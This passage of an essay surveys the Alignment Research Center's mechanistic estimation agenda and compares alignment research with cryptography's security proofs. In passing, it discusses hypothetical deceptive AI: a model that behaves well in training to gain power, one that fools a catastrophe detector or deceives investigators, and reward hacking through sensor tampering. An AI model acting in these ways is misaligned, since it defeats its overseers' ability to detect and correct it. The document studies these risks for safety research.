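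Christiano answered that he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where analyses had failed in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, theorists can usually describe hypothetical attacks on a practical system, which remain possible because people don't give security much priority. He suggested SSH as a test. He guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its security proofs, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

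The 2009 attack partly supports Christiano's view that priorities are the main problem. Bellare and colleagues had recognised that decryption could fail in several ways, so they could see at least part of the gap in their model. But seven years passed before Albrecht and colleagues published the attack, and in the meantime most experts seem to have considered SSH sound. If Christiano is right, alignment researchers could do better by taking hypothetical failures more seriously. That is less reassuring if a company racing its competitors decides which known gaps are worth closing.

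Cryptographers also rely on systems they can't prove secure, such as AES, the standard cipher for most internet traffic. They have no proof of its security even from an assumption as plausible as the difficulty of factoring. They trust it largely because skilled people have spent more than two decades trying to break it. Their evidence resembles what Christiano hopes to have for an alignment method, and their reliance on AES counts against MIRI's slogan for AI that "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work". However, people who attack AES can test their ideas on the real cipher, and they know when they have succeeded.

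### Where the comparison breaks down

Christiano conceded that nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a graph. The guessing game is more like a graph, because someone can write down every message, key and permitted request, and a coin toss determines the correct answer. Cryptographers can't completely describe the surrounding networks, programs and error messages, which is where the SSH proof fell short. In alignment, the central concepts are vague as well. Researchers have no equivalent of the coin toss for determining whether a system has deceived someone, so they can't calculate a deceiver's advantage in the same way.

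Alignment also differs from cryptography in that a trained AI system could be both what its developers are trying to secure and what is looking for a way around their requirements. With a cipher, only the attackers look for gaps in the definition, and they are outside the system and can't change how it works. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares computer security, which means defending against intelligent opponents, with AI safety, which means designing a system that may be smarter than its designers and may find unforeseen ways to optimise its objective.

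Christiano made a related point to Dai, but took it as a reason to doubt the pessimism. He sees alignment as mostly a matter of not creating an opponent, which he thinks may work quite differently from defending against one. This difference could make alignment easier or harder than cryptography, depending on whether an imprecise method can prevent the opponent from arising.

Cryptographers can also gain a margin of safety by lengthening a cipher's key. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, while the user hardly notices. Nobody knows of a similar way to make deception by a trained network far harder with only a little more effort from its developers.

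### Energy before it had a definition

Cryptography's ideas were vague at first, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, points out that useful scientific concepts such as energy were too.

In the 1680s, Gottfried Leibniz argued with followers of René Descartes about which "force" moving bodies conserve. The Cartesians multiplied a body's size by its speed, while Leibniz multiplied its mass by the square of its speed. Neither total stayed constant in every collision. If two one-kilogram lumps of clay meet head-on at one metre per second and stick together, Leibniz's total falls from 2 to 0. In the 1840s, James Joule and others established that the missing quantity reappears as heat, by measuring how much a falling weight warms water when it turns a paddle. Physicists needed this result to state the conservation of energy in its general form. Once they took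 account of direction, the Cartesian quantity became momentum, which is also conserved.

The two sides had been arguing partly about different quantities under one name, and people who disagree about alignment may likewise have different targets in mind. The physicists' work was useful long before anyone resolved this, and they could hardly have started from the finished definition, since it depended on discoveries about heat. But they could drop weights and collide balls as often as they liked, and a bad definition of force harmed nobody while they corrected it.

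## Making progress with half-defined terms in the study of neural networks

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to study neural networks much as early physicists studied force, by solving precise problems while several central terms are still undefined. Their programme began as a follow-up to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, according to ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Christiano returned in 2026 to lead it. The programme is a good test of whether partial precision is enough, because it contains both theorems and ideas that nobody has managed to state precisely.

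### Estimating how often a network would fail

ARC wants to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would behave catastrophically, and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Testing random inputs is a poor way to make this estimate if failures are rare, since the tests will probably miss them.

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from a simple scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They then search for inputs that lead the model to set off the detector, and train the model not to produce such outputs. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem. ARC mainly works on calculating the detector's average value when catastrophes are too rare to turn up in tests.

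Knowing how the model and detector work can make it much easier to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector answers 1, meaning a catastrophe, only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Sampling would take around 10^18 runs to find one, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about three million. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

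Most researchers who study the internals of neural networks want explanations that people can understand. ARC expects the structure of a large network to be too complicated for such explanations. ARC's explanations would be written in a formal language, could be as long as the network itself, and would serve as input to an estimation algorithm.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC calls such an algorithm a mechanistic estimator, but admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its usual rule of thumb is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model does well on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not infer that it does well on average. The rule also covers the model's parts, so if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not infer that they do so on others.

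Another rule of thumb is to break the network into pieces that are both simple and independent of each other. A single neuron is too simple to produce deception on its own, but checking neurons one at a time would miss deception that depends on how they interact.

ARC illustrates the idea with prime factors. Take each whole number i up to 2^30 (about a billion) and count its prime factors. The value λ(i) is +1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The task is to estimate the average of λ over these numbers after checking only m of them.

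Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds 60 with an even count and 40 with an odd one, so their values add up to 20.

| Method | Assumption about the unchecked numbers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | They resemble the checked ones | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| Mechanistic | Their values average zero | 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002 |

The two methods add up the same values, but sampling divides the sum by m and the mechanistic estimate divides it by 2^30. The person may choose the 100 numbers at random in both cases. The second method is mechanistic because the checked numbers don't change the guess about the others.

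If λ behaved like a series of coin tosses, its average over this range would typically be about 0.00003 from zero. The mechanistic estimate would be off by about that much, while sampling 100 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.1. But if every number had an even count, the mechanistic estimate after 100 checks would still be 100/2^30, when the right answer was 1. ARC responds that such a pattern would have a reason, which somebody could supply to the estimator as advice.

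The mechanistic estimate assumes that λ averages zero and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. ARC calls such assumptions heuristic, meaning that people may use them without proof, and a heuristic argument chains several together. ARC notes that mathematicians have proved the first assumption and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed.

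The second assumption doesn't follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ up to N grows more slowly than N^(1/2 + δ) for every δ above zero, which is about as slowly as a sum of coin tosses. This limits the total, but the individual values can still be related. Taken literally, the second assumption is false, because multiplying a number by 4 adds two prime factors, so λ(4i) always equals λ(i). For example, λ(5) also gives the values for 20 and 80. The hypothesis implies that the average is very close to zero over long ranges, but it doesn't support the argument that led to that guess.

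### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling. To state it, let M be an architecture, meaning the general design of a network, and let θ be the weights of a particular one. Its input has two parts, a context c and the remaining bits x. The matching sampling principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

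1. G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. For random c, the average squared error of G's estimate of the network's mean output over x is at most ε² times the average variance of that output.
3. G is mechanistic.

In symbols, the second condition is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The right-hand side is the error that sampling would make with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, G has to be as accurate as sampling with 10,000 runs, and take about the same time.

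ARC's first attempt had no context c, so it had a trivial solution in which the explanation contained the answer. With a context of 100 bits, there are 2^100 answers, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the network. The explanation has to contain more general information about how the network works.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks a large enough surprise must have a cause. Suppose a rough heuristic argument gives a 50% chance that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1, but the circuit actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause may be that some gates share inputs, which the rough argument left out and an explanation can include. Or only the first 10 bits may affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 possible settings give a 1. The explanation can then be that only those bits matter, and the estimator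 can try all 1,024 settings.

An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it. In the "train and explain" version, a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Building the explanation during training is also how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) addresses the danger that a finished network might be obfuscated. If explaining a network takes as much computation as training it, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. A company in a close race might not agree that such a method is competitive.

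The principle has a serious gap as a formal problem statement because its third condition depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC can't define. Without that condition, the conjecture is trivially true, since ordinary sampling meets the first two. ARC accepts that the statement isn't fully formal, but says its researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work.

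The definition matters less when an estimator clearly beats sampling, because that is a notable result whatever anyone calls the method. ARC expects to beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

### A theorem about wide random networks

The best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies an activation function to every result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width n is the number of units in each layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes a multilayer perceptron with random weights and estimates its average output over random inputs without running it on any of them.

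For example, suppose a single unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, where the inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The result is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. A one-line calculation then gives the average after ReLU as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

In later layers, the values no longer follow a normal curve exactly. Wu and colleagues describe them with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages, variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far the values depart from a normal curve. The algorithm has four steps:

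1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K.
2. Write down the cumulants of the inputs.
3. Use the weights and the activation function to calculate approximate cumulants for the next layer, and repeat until the last layer.
4. Output the average, which is the first cumulant.

The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows. A larger K therefore gives a better estimate of a wide network, but takes more computation.

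To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm matches this, and that a faster version takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorems have several conditions:

- The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n.
- The inputs follow a standard normal distribution.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
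- The activation functions are polynomials, although Wu and colleagues expect to be able to extend the proofs to others.
- The tolerance ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and for the faster version ε² is at most about 1/n².

The first theorem has the same gap as the matching sampling principle. It states only that some procedure achieves a certain error in a certain time, and sampling does that too. The new part is that the procedure uses no samples, but that isn't part of the theorem's statement. The faster version doesn't have this problem, because sampling can't meet its time limit.

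In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method's advantage over sampling shrank as the networks got deeper. With two hidden layers, the best versions needed about a thousandth as much arithmetic as sampling for the same accuracy. With four, they needed between a hundredth and a tenth as much. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. They also often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had tuned the code for the hardware. Large language models have far more layers and a more complicated design.

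The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of some networks so that they output 1 only if a value exceeded 3. They then compared the estimator with sampling, using 5,695 samples so that both took about as much arithmetic. Sampling is worse than guessing zero when the event is rarer than one in 5,695. The estimator's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. This is the finding most relevant to ARC, because the failures ARC worries about may be too rare to sample.

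But a random network hasn't learned anything, so the question of whether it is deceptive doesn't arise. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training. ARC doesn't have a method for doing this and expects it to be much harder to find, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm ignores them.

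### Coincidences in random circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs explanations of the structure of trained networks to exist. ARC researcher Eric Neyman turned a version of the belief that they do exist into a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate preserves information, so no two inputs give the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has the property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

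- For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle of all the possible strings, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2^−n of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

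(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output, so we would expect about a thousand to do so. The chance that none do is around 10^−445.

Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, has P because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with P has some feature that can be described by a short string and checked by a fast algorithm. It is meant to capture the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

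The advice string serves as a heuristic argument, because it only has to make the property plausible. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. The calculation then gives it about a 1/e chance, or 37%, of having P. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P, and will probably accept many that don't, since there is no visible difference between them. The 99% allows for these mistakes, because few random circuits have this much structure.

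If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think this is false. Neyman shows the connection by turning any yes-or-no circuit into a reversible one that has P exactly when the original never answers yes. (The footnote with this proof has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable".)

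ARC discarded earlier versions before settling on this one. In the first, the supposedly surprising property was that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1, but this isn't surprising because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same output. A verifier could also succeed without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. A separate version about counting triangles in random graphs was true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason.

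Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture since 2025. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which the verifier wrongly accepts an arbitrarily small share of the circuits without P. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false but points out that a refutation would be hard to find. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true, as long as P is as rare as it seems. A refutation would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle whether the complexity class P (unrelated to the property P) equals NP. Neyman doubts that a proof is possible either, because it might have to rule out every circuit that has the property by chance.

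In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) consider a similar conjecture about neural networks, which requires random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that wide, deep networks meet this requirement if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard normal inputs. With plain ReLU, outputs for different inputs become more alike with every layer, but subtracting ReLU's average of about 0.4 prevents this. They also propose a new surprising property, that none of a chosen set of inputs gives an output whose numbers are all negative. They argue that if the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

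Even a proof of the conjecture would give ARC less than it needs, because the proof would show only that an advice string exists, not that anyone can find it or that it describes the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

### The parts without a definition

| Part of ARC's plan | What is precise | What is still vague |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating average behaviour | Limits on time and error, with proofs for wide random networks | What makes an estimator mechanistic |
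| Explaining structure | The conjecture about reversible circuits | How to write structure down and find it during training |
| Handling real inputs | Cases where the inputs come from a known family, such as normal curves with an unknown average | What counts as a plausible input for a deployed model |
| Detecting outputs that are good for the wrong reasons | Nothing yet | What counts as the same reason |
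| Choosing what to align to | The kind of mathematical object required | Which one to use |

ARC's best guess is that an explanation of structure should be a kind of compression. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, shows why ordinary compression isn't enough. A short program with the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specifies every weight in the network. But running that program means repeating all of the training. ARC suggests a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

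Mechanistic anomaly detection is even less developed. In the diamond example, the camera shows the diamond during training because the diamond is really there. A detector would learn this explanation and raise an alarm if the camera later showed the diamond for some other reason, such as tampering. ARC thinks that a working detector would solve both deception and reward hacking. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

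But a new reason can be harmless. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in training, and the AI system shoots them down. The diamond is safe, but it is unclear whether it is safe "for the usual reason". A strict detector will raise false alarms whenever a thief tries something new, and loosening it might let tampering through. A betrayal may also not count as unusual if the model behaved well in training only to gain power, since its motive is the same in both cases.

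The last gap is the lack of a precise target for alignment. ARC's tools need a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, even if it would be impossibly slow to compute. One candidate target is an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future selves. The function would then have to distinguish improving the world from persuading users that it has improved. ARC calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and expects that nobody will be able to test such ideas for years.

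### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, begins with facts that have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" simply because the words appear together in its training data. Any explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But someone who does that might also take as given that "this model behaves well whenever people ask it to", and could then miss that the model is deceptive.

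Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can decide what to explain. Ordinary training uses a network's capacity for whatever improves its performance. A search for explanations has to uncover scheming even when doing so doesn't improve performance, without wasting effort on countless details that don't matter. He knows of no method that does both.

Another problem arises when an AI system hires people or builds a second AI. The explanation may then be that these helpers pursue the goal they were given, which doesn't show whether they do so honestly.

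A 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, accepts that the old plan had these weaknesses and describes a more ambitious one. ARC used to think it might have to take some logical facts as given, for example that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything about a computation and take only facts about the outside world as given. The estimator should be able to calculate, more accurately than by playing out games, how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning. "This model always behaves well" would not count as a simple fact about the world, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

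ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviour to explain. A single explanation, about as long as the network, should cover everything the network has learned, and the estimator can work out unimportant details given enough time. The reply agrees with Matolcsi's last objection, that aligning one AI system doesn't guarantee that the systems it builds will be aligned.

The new plan is clearer, partly because it is easier to see what would count as failure. It also moves much of the difficulty to an earlier stage, since explaining everything about a computation is harder than explaining selected parts. The preference for simple facts is plausible but untested. To test it, ARC must first be able to explain trained networks in simpler settings, where the inputs have an exact mathematical description.

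Half-defined terms can make research plans hard to explain, as Matolcsi found. He volunteered to write up ARC's plans, but in 15 months he never managed to describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best. With the matching sampling principle, ARC can now more easily ask one mathematician to extend the perceptron result to a different kind of network and another to study a different sort of computation, without either having to understand the whole plan.

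### Whether this counts as progress on alignment

The strongest evidence in ARC's favour is that adopting a measurable target led to progress, even though "mechanistic" remained undefined. ARC introduced the basic method of tracking cumulants in 2022, but had no standard for how accurate an estimate should be. Trying to beat sampling then led it to two important corrections to the algorithm. When Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm without these corrections, its error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

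This was progress on estimation, however, and training a network to lower an estimate of its failures would turn that estimate into a proxy. The theorems limit the error averaged over random weights, but training doesn't choose weights at random. It would tend to favour weights for which the estimate is too low. ARC recognises that it needs an estimator that stays accurate under such training, but it doesn't have one for trained networks. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suggest this may be because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

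A commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) made the more basic objection that alignment isn't a fact about a model's computation. Whether an employee followed a manager's wishes depends on what the manager meant, what they both knew and who else was affected. Similarly, a complete explanation of a network wouldn't show which of its actions count as manipulation.

Christiano's answers to other readers show how ARC hopes to avoid some of these words. If a chess program stopped trying to win, its estimated chance of winning would fall, because the explanation of the program includes whatever normally makes it win. The explanation would never include a statement that the program had stopped trying. Similarly, people could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump if the model starts trying to take over. This replaces "trying"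 with a question about what people would observe. It doesn't help if the model could also deceive the investigators, and Christiano agrees that philosophical work remains on how to refer to the causes of what people observe.

He describes the programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

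The Alignment Research Center (ARC) provides an early test in *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. One way to judge an explanation of such a network is by how closely it predicts the network's accuracy for a given amount of computation. For a network that picks one of ten numbers, 10% is a valid mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, but a very crude one. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC still couldn't fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining these would be a huge milestone.

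In a reply, one reader claimed to have calculated the accuracy of a 432-parameter network in the collection from its weights, matching sampling to six decimal places. The code is private, so other people can't check this. The close match alone doesn't prove the claim, because sorting the errors found in a sample into categories would also reproduce the sampled accuracy exactly. ARC's rule of thumb is precise enough to suggest asking whether the calculation would have given the same answer if nobody had run the network.
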